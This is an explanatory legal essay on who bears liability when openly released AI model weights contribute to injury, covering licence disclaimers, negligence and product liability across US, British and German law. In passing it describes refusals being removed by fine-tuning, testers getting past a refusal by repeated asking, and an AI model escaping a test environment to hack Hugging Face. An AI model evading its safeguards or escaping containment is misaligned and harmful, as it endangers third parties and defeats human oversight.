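# Liability for harms from openly released AI models and components

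## What is an open AI release, and what does liability law ask?

Liability for openly released AI is the part of private law that determines who pays when an AI model or component that someone has published for free download contributes to an injury. Companies, universities and individuals publish models this way, usually under a licence with a blanket disclaimer, which supplies the work "as is" and excludes all warranties and liability. Whether the disclaimer works, and against whom, depends on contract law, negligence law and special rules for defective products. Courts have only begun to apply these to AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists the first large batch of American injury suits over general-purpose models. Those suits concern chatbots that the defendants, companies such as OpenAI and Character Technologies, run themselves, so they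 will not settle some of the questions raised by models that anyone can download.

### What a developer can publish

A modern AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A training program starts with more or less random weights, gives the model an example, compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the weights so that the next output is slightly better. It repeats this until the outputs are reliably good. The result is a very large file that even the model's makers mostly cannot interpret. A recent example is *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), which anyone can download from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under a licence specific to that model.

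An open release means publishing a model's weights, or another component, for anyone to download, run and change. A developer can also publish the training data and the code used to train or run the model. Many people publish adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change the behaviour of somebody else's model and do nothing without it. Others publish safety filters, which are separate programs, often small models, that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

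Few open releases include every part of an AI system. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide a system into eight layers, from the computing hardware to the people who do the work, and argue that each has its own degree of openness. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. "Open-weight" is therefore the more accurate name for most of what people call open-source AI.

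Harm can begin in any of these components, and the person who published the component may not have made the product that caused the injury. Nobel and colleagues give two examples. Investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset, on which developers had trained popular image generators. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on GPT-J, a model that someone else had openly released. Safety filters present a different problem, since the likely complaint is that somebody relied on one and it failed to block something harmful.

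### How a download differs from access through a server

Most of the strongest models are instead released in closed form. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests too. This gives the developer a good deal of control. It can watch for suspicious patterns of use, ask customers to prove who they are, ban them, retrain the model when someone finds a fault, or withdraw it. It can even let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights.

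The releaser, meaning the person or organisation that first publishes the model, permanently loses that control once someone downloads it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, describes the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The releaser cannot recall copies, see what people do with them on private machines, or force anyone to install a fix. Suppose a developer learns that its model encourages the delusions of mentally ill users. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can change it that afternoon. If the developer has released the weights, it can publish a better version and hope that people switch.

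The safeguards inside the weights are fragile too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with "a modicum of technical sophistication", as Ramakrishnan puts it, can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. Researchers have not yet developed safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Sometimes fine-tuning isn't even needed. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

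A releaser may also not know everything its model can do. A little fine-tuning, or extra software around the model, can considerably improve its performance on a task, and the best way to do this may emerge only after publication. Nearly all the care a releaser can take therefore has to come before the upload, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

Closed models can be unsafe too. Ramakrishnan calls their safeguards "decidedly imperfect", and thieves can steal their weights. Developers can also choose something between open and closed release, such as giving trusted researchers the weights and everyone else API access.

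The loss of control is also much of the appeal for downloaders, who can keep their data on their own machines and build on a model that no supplier can alter or discontinue. Safety researchers who study the inner workings of models generally need the weights themselves. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks the defensive benefit is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

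### The law a stranger needs

Contract law enforces agreements between the people who made them. A licence with a disclaimer relies largely on contract law, so it is doubtful whether it binds people who never agreed to it. Tort law covers injuries between people who may have had no prior dealings, such as a driver and a pedestrian. Its most general claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove four things.

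The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a **duty** to take care. Courts usually accept readily that a duty exists where conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, but they are much more reluctant where the loss is only financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under existing American negligence law, that customer would probably recover nothing, even if the developer was careless.

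**Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done. American judges often explain this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Say that another month of testing would cost a developer $200,000 and would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 2% to 1%. The testing is worth 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000, so skipping it is careless. With AI the trouble is P, for which nobody has good figures.

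**Causation** requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Someone else's deliberate crime can break that link, but a court may still hold the defendant liable if the possibility of such a crime is what made the conduct risky.

**Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

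Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. It has long applied to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and some scholars want to extend it to AI. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than its maker and buyers.

Product liability, the special rules that make manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from defective products, is strict in part. One reason is evidence. In a well-known 1944 opinion about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the Californian judge Roger Traynor observed that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as the manufacturer does. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

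- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable however careful it was. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a file that somebody corrupted or tampered with before it reached the user.
- A **design defect** affects every unit. The usual test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A claimant might argue that the developer should have removed instructions for making poisons from the training data.
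- A **warning defect** is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk, for instance where the documentation omits a known tendency to invent drug doses.

Every intact copy of a model contains the same weights, so a dangerous tendency will normally be a matter of design. Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious misbehaviour by a model is a manufacturing defect. The classification matters because the usual tests for design and warning defects depend on what was reasonable, which brings them close to negligence. "Strict" product liability may thus help victims less than its name suggests, although some American courts ask instead what safety consumers expect, and EU law has a broadly similar test. Product liability also applies only to products, and no American state court has clearly resolved whether software is one.

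### Three injuries from one model

An invented case will help to test these rules. A company called Tarn trains a capable language model to refuse dangerous requests. It publishes the weights for free under a permissive licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model and includes a blanket disclaimer. Joost, a hobbyist who finds the refusals tiresome, removes most of them by fine-tuning the model and posts his version online, also for free. Medley, a start-up, builds Joost's version into a paid app that answers questions about medicines.

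Three people are harmed. Dana, who subscribes to Medley's app, follows the app's advice on combining two drugs and damages her kidneys. Felix downloads Tarn's original weights, runs the model on his own computer and asks how to clean a water tank. He mixes the chemicals listed in the model's answer and injures his lungs. Ruth has never used the app or any version of the model. A criminal uses Joost's version to break into the network of the hospital where she is a patient, and she suffers brain damage when the equipment supporting her stops.

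Felix took the model under Tarn's licence. Dana accepted Medley's terms and has probably never heard of Tarn, and Ruth accepted no terms at all. They also face different obstacles in suing Tarn. The disclaimer weakens Felix's case, as perhaps does his own failure to check a chemical recipe. Dana has to explain why Tarn should be liable for a model that Joost altered and Medley sold. Ruth has to show that Tarn should be liable despite both Joost's changes and a deliberate crime. All three may still want to sue Tarn, because Joost has no money, Medley may go out of business at the first large claim, and the police may never find the criminal.

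### Should the disclaimer protect Tarn?

That is the central question, and it concerns what the law ought to do as well as what it does. The long tradition of free software supports Tarn's side, because its authors give their work away and its users take it as they find it. So does the fear that liability would stop people publishing. But someone bears the loss whatever the licence contains, and in Ruth's case it is someone who had no say and got no benefit.

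Ruth's claim depends heavily on what the model Tarn released could do. If it could barely write a paragraph, the criminal gained nothing from it and her claim fails on causation. A model that can plan and carry out a break-in raises both P and L in Hand's formula and makes the crime far easier to foresee.

By late 2026, open-weight models were well into that second category. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that three leading closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored 53, and that only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, was ahead. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index that allows comparison over several years, and measured each open model's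 lag from the date a public closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The skill relevant to Ruth's claim is hacking. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, got as far as a leading closed model from the previous November, and a full-length run cost an estimated $46. Across its tests, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for a later model, GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably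 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that Moonshot AI's model had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither finished the hardest one. Such simulations are easier to attack than a well-defended company, but a hospital with old equipment and a small IT staff may not be well defended.

The lag also bears on causation. If several equally capable models were already free to download, Tarn can argue that the criminal would have used another. That argument is much weaker for the first open model to reach a given level of capability. Closed models reached that level months earlier, but their developers could watch for attacks and cut off the attacker. Tarn might reply that determined criminals get round those safeguards, and sometimes they do, but the first open release at that level still adds more to what criminals can do than one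 that follows a year later.

Dana's position is becoming common. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both, though open models reached finished products less often, by 12 percentage points. In August, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but other figures also suggest that open models are widely used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs models on its servers for paying customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Many people therefore use an open-weight model without downloading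 anything or seeing the licence under which its maker disclaimed all liability. A hosting company like Fireworks can monitor these customers and cut them off, even though the releaser cannot.

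## Whom do open-source disclaimers bind?

Tarn's lawyers did not have to write their own disclaimer. Nobel and colleagues observe that open-source licences "almost universally" exclude warranties and liability, and most developers copy a standard text written for ordinary software, long before anyone could download a model that could break into computers. These texts look alike but differ in ways that matter when someone is harmed.

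### The standard texts

The shortest is the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*. It lets anyone use, change and sell the software on the one condition that copies keep the copyright and permission notice. Its closing paragraph, in capitals, provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for "any claim, damages or other liability", whether in contract, tort or otherwise. The paragraph does not specify whose claims it excludes, so read literally, it covers Ruth's as well as Felix's.

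The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) is more carefully worded. Section 7 removes warranties and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the work suits their purpose. Section 8 excludes damages under any legal theory, expressly including negligence, but only liability "to You", meaning whoever exercises the permissions in the licence, which Ruth does not do. Section 8 also does not apply where applicable law requires liability, "such as deliberate and grossly negligent acts". Section 9 contains a narrow indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's liability. A redistributor who offers customers its own warranty must protect the original contributors against claims that result from that warranty.

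Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3) disclaims warranties in section 15, as far as the law permits, and puts the entire risk of the program's quality and performance on the user. Section 16 excludes liability "to you" for damages, including "losses sustained by you or third parties". The reference to third parties prevents a user who has had to compensate someone else from recovering that money from the author, but it does not limit that other person's own claim against the author. Under section 17, a court that cannot enforce these terms as written should apply the local law closest to "an absolute waiver of all civil liability", unless the copy came with a paid warranty.

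### Licences for open-weight models

Many leading models use these texts unchanged. According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash carry the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B carries Apache 2.0. Several flagship models now have their own terms, but the additions are mostly commercial. Kimi K3's licence, which Moonshot AI adapted from MIT, requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Alibaba sets the threshold at $50 million for Qwen3.8-Max and extends the requirement to makers of coding and office assistants.

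Moonshot adjusted the disclaimer for AI by excluding warranties for "any output and results" as well as for the software. The licence has no exception for mandatory law and no indemnity, and its only general limit on use of the model is that users must obey the law.

Meta set stricter terms for its older Llama models. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* also disclaims warranties for outputs, except those the law requires. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) reproduces a clause from Meta's Llama licence that obliges the user to indemnify Meta against any third party's claim arising from the user's use or distribution of the model. If Tarn had copied that clause, Ruth could still sue Tarn, and Tarn could then demand the money from Joost, who has none. Even with a richer user, Tarn might not recover the money, because American courts commonly refuse to read an indemnity as covering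 a party's own negligence unless the wording is clear, and this clause does not mention negligence.

Meta also restricts what people may do with Llama. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, point out that a list of forbidden uses is incompatible with the standard definition of open-source software, which does not allow a licence to discriminate between purposes. They also mention "badLlama", a version without the original safeguards, which plausibly breaches Meta's licence. A breach may entitle the releaser to end the licence or sue, but neither remedy deters a criminal who uses a false name. In an injury case, the releaser could present the list as a precaution, while the victim could use it as proof that the releaser foresaw the misuse.

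Some licences restrict where a model may be used. Huxiu reports that the licence for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, the EU, the UK and South Korea, although organisations there can apply for permission. MiniMax's head of developer relations attributed the American exclusion to a lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and the company attributed the others to unsettled regulation. Such exclusions may reduce a releaser's exposure more than additional disclaimer language would, but only if people obey them, and users can easily pass files across borders.

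### Warranties, damages and tort claims

A blanket disclaimer bundles together three legal effects, and courts are much more tolerant of some than of others.

The disclaimer removes warranties, which are promises about quality. In the United States these come mainly from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that nearly every state has adopted. When a merchant sells goods, the Code implies a promise of merchantability, meaning that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. Section 2-316 lets the seller exclude this promise with conspicuous wording that mentions merchantability, or with a phrase such as "as is". The disclaimer is in capitals to make it conspicuous. But Tarn sold nothing, so there may be no implied promise to exclude, unless a court decides to treat the download like a sale.

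Express promises are harder to cancel. Suppose Tarn's documentation includes a promise that the model will not give out recipes for toxic gases. Where the Code applies, a general disclaimer does not cancel a specific promise like this if the two cannot reasonably be read as consistent.

A disclaimer also limits the damages that one party can recover from the other. Businesses often agree to such limits, and courts usually enforce them. Section 2-719(3) of the Code lets a seller exclude consequential damages (losses that follow from a product's failure, such as lost profits) unless the exclusion is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. The Code presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable when consumer goods injure somebody, but not when the loss is commercial.

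A disclaimer's most ambitious effect is to bar tort claims. The general law gives people a right not to be carelessly injured, whether or not Tarn has promised them anything, so Tarn needs them to give up that right in advance. Courts ask whether the injured person really gave it up, and then whether the law should allow people to do so.

A disclaimer's wording can decide whether it covers negligence. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), New York's highest court refused to enforce a parachuting school's release against a student because it did not plainly cover the school's own negligence. Of the Apache, MIT and GPLv3 licenses, Apache's is the safest for developers by that standard, since it names negligence. MIT's refers only to "tort", and GPLv3's limitation of liability mentions neither term.

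### Does a free download make a contract?

Besides agreement, a contract in American and English law generally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. Felix neither paid nor promised anything. Under section 9 of GPLv3, a user does not even have to accept the licence to receive or run a copy. In *GPL developer protections*, a post to a mailing list about open-source licences, Schleizer (2019) asked whether a user could stop reading after section 9 and never reach the disclaimers.

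The same list had discussed this puzzle twelve years earlier. Cowan (2007), in *GPL*, replied that a disclaimer needs no acceptance because it resembles a "Batteries not included" notice. The comparison suits warranties, where the giver merely declines to promise something. It works badly for negligence, because a "not liable if the battery explodes" label would take away a right that the child who opens the box already has. Dixon (2007), in *GPL*, answered more cautiously that people can accept terms by implication, but that without some sign of assent, whether the terms bind them remains open to dispute.

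The case law is closer to Dixon. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users had clicked a button to download a free program, and the licence terms were visible only to someone who scrolled down the page. A federal appeals court held that the users had not agreed to those terms, because a reasonable person would not have noticed them. Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 offers short commands that fetch and start the model, and someone can copy one without ever opening the licence. A releaser who makes every downloader tick a box to accept the licence is in a much stronger position.

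People who modify or redistribute software are easier to bind than people who only run it, because copying or changing a copyrighted work requires permission, and the licence grants that permission on conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about free model-railway software, an appeals court held that a developer who charges nothing can still enforce such conditions through copyright law. So Joost, who altered Tarn's model and posted the result, looks more like a party to the licence than Felix does.

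American copyright protects works by human authors, however, and it is doubtful whether it covers model weights, which are numbers produced by a training program. If it doesn't, Joost may never have needed Tarn's permission to use the weights, and the argument that he accepted the terms by using them is weaker.

Tarn could argue that its disclaimer works as a notice. English judges used to let landowners exclude liability to visitors by putting up a sign. In *Ashdown v. Samuel Williams* (1957), railway trucks injured a woman taking a short cut across private land. Although she had signed nothing, she lost because the owner had posted notices at the edge of the land. Perhaps a releaser can likewise give permission on the understanding that users take the risk. But this can only work against someone who used the permission and had a fair chance to read the notice.

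Large hosting companies, by contrast, increasingly have real contracts. Huxiu reports that the American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot that includes technical support and early access to new models. It also reports that Moonshot has asked some partners for up to 30% of related revenue. Such partners can bargain over liability, which Felix could not do.

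### What American law lets people sign away

Courts have rarely had to decide what happens if someone like Felix did agree to the terms. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) describes a long tradition of not suing over bad open-source code, supported by "sticky license terms" and strong ideological commitments. A judge would therefore probably have to reason from older cases about physical products and services.

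The most famous case is *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen, who was injured when the steering failed ten days after delivery. The small print on the back of the order form limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts and excluded all other warranties. New Jersey's supreme court refused to enforce it. The main American carmakers all used the same form, so a buyer could not get better terms from a competitor. The court also allowed Helen to claim, although only her husband had signed.

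Open-source licences are at least as uniform as that car warranty, and downloaders can't pay more for a copy without the disclaimer. But Plymouth took the Henningsens' money, unlike a developer who gives a model away. An ordinary family also had to buy a car from somebody, whereas Felix could have used a closed model or looked up how to clean a water tank.

*Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) deals with negligence directly. Hugo Tunkl entered a charitable research hospital that made patients sign away any claim for the carelessness of its staff. California's supreme court held the release invalid because it affected the public interest, and listed six features of agreements that do so:

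- the business is of a type suitable for public regulation;
- it provides a service of great importance, often a practical necessity;
- it offers that service to any member of the public, or any who meet set standards;
- it has a decisive advantage in bargaining power;
- it uses a standard contract, with no option to pay extra for protection against negligence;
- the customer's person or property comes under its control.

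An agreement need not have all the *Tunkl* characteristics to be invalid. Tarn's licence is a standard form offered to everyone, with no option to buy more protection. But Felix ran the model on his own computer, outside Tarn's control, and a hobbyist's chatbot is less essential than hospital care. Dana would have a stronger argument under *Tunkl* against Medley, which advises paying customers about medicines.

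The hospital argued, as AI developers might, that lawsuits would divert money from research and that nobody yet knew the proper standard of care in experimental medicine. The court replied that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would take into account that the treatment was experimental. This answers much of the worry about applying negligence law to a young technology, but it does not help a small developer that cannot afford to defend even a case it would win.

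States differ widely on whether to enforce advance releases of liability for negligence. Many enforce clearly worded releases for gyms, skiing and other recreation, while a few, such as Virginia, refuse to enforce any that cover negligent personal injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), however, which arose from a girl's drowning at a summer camp, California's supreme court held that an advance release generally cannot cover gross negligence, and courts in most other states take a similar view. A licence therefore probably offers little protection to a developer who releases a model or component knowing that it poses a grave danger.

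If a model counts as a product, Felix hardly needs any of these cases. Under Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, disclaimers and waivers do not bar or reduce valid product liability claims for harm to persons from new products. The rule covers "other distributors" as well as sellers, so releasing a model for free would not by itself make the disclaimer effective. But it is limited to bodily harm and requires a valid product liability claim, and whether software is a product remains unsettled. If weights are a product, the disclaimer almost certainly fails against Felix's lung injury. Otherwise, he has to argue about assent, wording and public policy in whichever state hears the case.

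### Britain and Germany

British law makes most of that argument unnecessary. Under section 2 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury resulting from its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other kinds of loss only if the exclusion is reasonable. The Act covers notices as well as contract terms, so it applies to the landowner's sign, and it hardly matters whether a download forms a contract. For consumers, the ban on excluding liability for death and injury is now in section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Under that section, people do not accept a risk merely because they knew of the term or agreed to it. Tarn's disclaimer is therefore no defence in Britain to a claim for Felix's injury. Both statutes regulate people acting in the course of a business or profession, so Joost, a hobbyist, could probably still rely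 on his disclaimer.

Section 276 of Germany's Civil Code prevents anyone from excluding liability for deliberate harm in advance. Under Section 309, standard terms, which include practically every open-source licence, also cannot exclude liability for negligent injury to life, body or health, or for any harm caused by gross negligence. Section 309 is written for consumers, but German courts apply much the same limits to contracts between businesses.

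German courts also decline to narrow an excessive term to what the law allows. Instead, the whole exclusion is void and the ordinary statutory rules apply. Phrases such as "to the extent permitted by applicable law" generally do not save it, because a consumer cannot tell from them what rights remain. Apache's exception for gross negligence is therefore less useful in Germany than it looks, because the license still excludes liability for injuries caused by ordinary negligence. For the same reason, German judges would normally refuse to follow the instruction in section 17 of GPLv3.

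But under section 521, a donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence. German lawyers often classify free software licensing as a gift, and in 1984 the Federal Court of Justice applied section 521 to tort claims as well. In that case, a processor had given a farmer potato pulp as cattle feed, and the animals became ill. The court held that the donor's reduced liability covered the harm because the missing warning concerned the gift itself. Under German law, Felix might therefore defeat the disclaimer completely and still lose unless he could show that Tarn was grossly negligent, because Tarn's protection would come from having made a gift, whatever its licence contained. A company that releases weights to attract customers for a paid service, or that takes a share of its partners' revenue, has a weaker claim to be a donor.

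A foreign releaser cannot easily avoid either country's rules, because courts in both countries usually decide injury claims under the law of the place where the harm occurred. EU product liability law separately forbids contract terms that exclude liability.

### Who is left with a claim against Tarn

The disclaimer is most effective against Medley. Its managers chose the model for business reasons and could have read the licence, which the MIT text requires every copy to include. If the model's mistakes led to refunds and lost subscribers, American courts would very probably hold Medley to the terms, assuming it had a claim for such losses at all. A British court would ask whether the exclusion was reasonable, and a start-up that built a medical product on a free model would struggle to show that it was unreasonable. Medley would also find it hard to recover from Tarn what it had paid Dana,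 unless the companies had made a separate recourse agreement.

In much of the United States, the disclaimer probably defeats Felix's claim for a ruined water tank, provided that he accepted the licence. It is unlikely to defeat his claim for the injury to his lungs if model weights are a product. Even if he overcomes the disclaimer, he would still have to prove a defect or carelessness.

Dana never received a copy of Tarn's model, so she never received its licence. She did accept Medley's terms, and Medley could write those to protect its suppliers too. Shipping companies have long used such clauses to protect the dockworkers who unload their cargo. But the same limits on excluding liability for personal injury would apply, and Tarn cannot count on a company it has never dealt with to include such a clause.

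Ruth's position is that two people can agree on who bears a loss between themselves, but they cannot agree away someone else's rights. If a man hires a car and promises never to sue the hire company over its brakes, his promise does not bind a pedestrian he runs over. The MIT licence's reference to "any claim" does not change this, because the authors cannot release themselves from a duty to a stranger by announcing that they have none. Nor can Tarn treat the licence as a warning that Ruth chose to ignore, because she was in a hospital bed, never saw it, and had no use for the permission it gave.

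The same would be true if the hospital had run Tarn's model itself. The hospital could give up its own claims against Tarn, but not Ruth's.

In Ruth's case, "as is" leaves Tarn only an argument about the facts. Nobel and colleagues explain that a developer who releases components in this way, and gives up control over them, can argue that its conduct was not a close enough cause of what others later did, and that it should not be blamed for failing to build safeguards that no user could remove. Those are serious obstacles for Ruth, but they concern causation and breach, and Tarn could raise them just as well if it had published the weights without a licence.

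## How did software escape product liability, and is that ending?

If model weights are a product, Felix has a strong answer to Tarn's disclaimer. Product status would also help him at trial. Under a California jury instruction on defective design, reprinted in Ramakrishnan, a claimant who shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing the injury wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant was careless.

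For decades, people rarely brought product liability claims over software, although no statute protected its makers. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that even Section 230, the federal law known for shielding internet companies, covers only what other people post on their sites. The protection came from judges, who applied several older rules that happened to suit software companies well.

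### Cars and power tools

Until the early twentieth century, someone injured by a badly made product could usually sue only the business that sold it to them, because they had no contract with the manufacturer. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a manufacturer owes a duty of care if its product will predictably endanger people when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use it.

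In the case of Tarn's model, Medley is roughly in Buick's position and Tarn in the wheel-maker's. Cardozo did not decide whether the wheel-maker would also have been liable, but thought its carelessness might be too remote from the accident.

Unlike MacPherson, William Greenman did not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In 1955 his wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. About two years later, a piece of wood flew out of the lathe and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate screws. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to complain under its warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Roger Traynor, the judge who had written about the Coca-Cola bottle, wrote for California's supreme court that the warranty rules were irrelevant. The court held that a manufacturer who sells a product knowing that people will use it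 without checking for defects is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. The American Law Institute adopted a similar rule in 1965, and most states followed.

Product liability was applied to software inside machines with little argument. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a fatal Toyota crash after an expert blamed the code that controlled the throttle. The car was plainly a product, so nobody had to decide whether its code was one. That question did arise for software sold by itself.

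### Lost money and licence terms

Most failures of ordinary software cost money without injuring anyone. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer generally cannot use tort law to recover purely financial losses when a product fails or damages only itself. Judges leave those losses to contract law because buyers and sellers can bargain over them in advance.

*Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994) shows how this worked for computers. A failed disk drive took a trucking company's system down for about 34 hours, and the company claimed more than $470,000 for the interruption. It argued that the failure had also destroyed its data, and that the data was separate property. A federal appeals court treated the data as part of the system the company had bought and rejected the tort claim.

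That left contract law, so a customer's claim depended on the terms the supplier had written. M.A. Mortenson, a construction company, used a program called Precision Bid Analysis to prepare its bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program repeatedly displayed an error message, but Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won the job. It then found its bid was $1.95 million too low. The program's maker, Timberline, had discovered the bug months earlier, decided it was not a major problem and sent a newer version to some of the customers who had run into it.

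Timberline's licence, which came with the disks, limited its liability to the licence fee. Mortenson said it had never agreed to this. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), Washington's supreme court held that the terms were part of the contract and that the limit was not unconscionable. Mortenson could therefore recover no more than the licence fee, even though Timberline had known about the fault.

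Together, the two rules protect software companies, because the first limits the customer to claims under a contract that the company wrote. Either rule could defeat a claim by Medley against Tarn for lost subscriptions. But the economic loss rule does not apply to bodily injury, so Felix, Dana and Ruth face a different obstacle, which is whether software counts as a "product".

### Products, services and information

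Judges first had to classify software in disputes about sales law, which covers goods but not services. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana court treated custom programming as a service, comparing the customer to a client who consults a lawyer. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a program on a disk is a good, much as recorded music is when sold on a CD.

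For product liability, section 19 of the third *Restatement* defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, qualify if their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible property. Services do not qualify, even when provided commercially. Judges have a lot of discretion because the test does not specify how close the analogy must be or which features matter most.

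Even if the disk or file is a product, the information in it may not be. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, but a federal appeals court held that although a book is a physical object, product liability does not extend to the ideas in it, partly because strict liability could discourage authors from sharing what they know. It also rejected their negligence claim, because a publisher has no general duty to check an author's facts.

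The same court had reached the opposite result for aeronautical charts. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), which arose from an airliner crash, it held that a chart for landing at Las Vegas was a defective product. Every figure on the chart was correct, but its two views appeared to be at the same scale when one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court went further and held Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a dangerous landing procedure issued by the government.

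The judges in *Winter* distinguished charts from books by comparing a chart to a compass. A pilot uses both as tools, whereas a reader takes in a book's ideas and decides what to do with them. The judges added that software might be treated like charts if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce.

A California drug case shows how a claimant can use that distinction. In *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a woman had a severe reaction to a medicine. Her pharmacy's leaflet omitted the warning about it because the pharmacy's software could print a shortened version. The software company argued that she was suing over information. The appeal court let her claim continue because she might be able to show that the program itself was defective, regardless of the text. Dana could argue something similar against Medley if, for example, its app cut the warnings from the model's answers to fit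 them on a phone screen.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a charitable foundation had developed a formula that New Jersey's courts used to help decide which defendants to release before trial. A man released under that system was accused of murder soon afterwards, and the victim's mother sued the foundation. A federal appeals court held that the formula was not a product because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed, and because the court regarded its recommendations as information. The decision is unfavorable to anyone suing the non-profit publisher of an AI model, but the opinion is not binding, and a short scoring formula is very different from a model that can run commands on a computer.

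### A plan to change the law by statute

In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. The administration wanted Congress to stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability, and to set higher standards for software in high-risk uses. A safe harbour would have protected companies from liability if they followed recognised practices for secure development.

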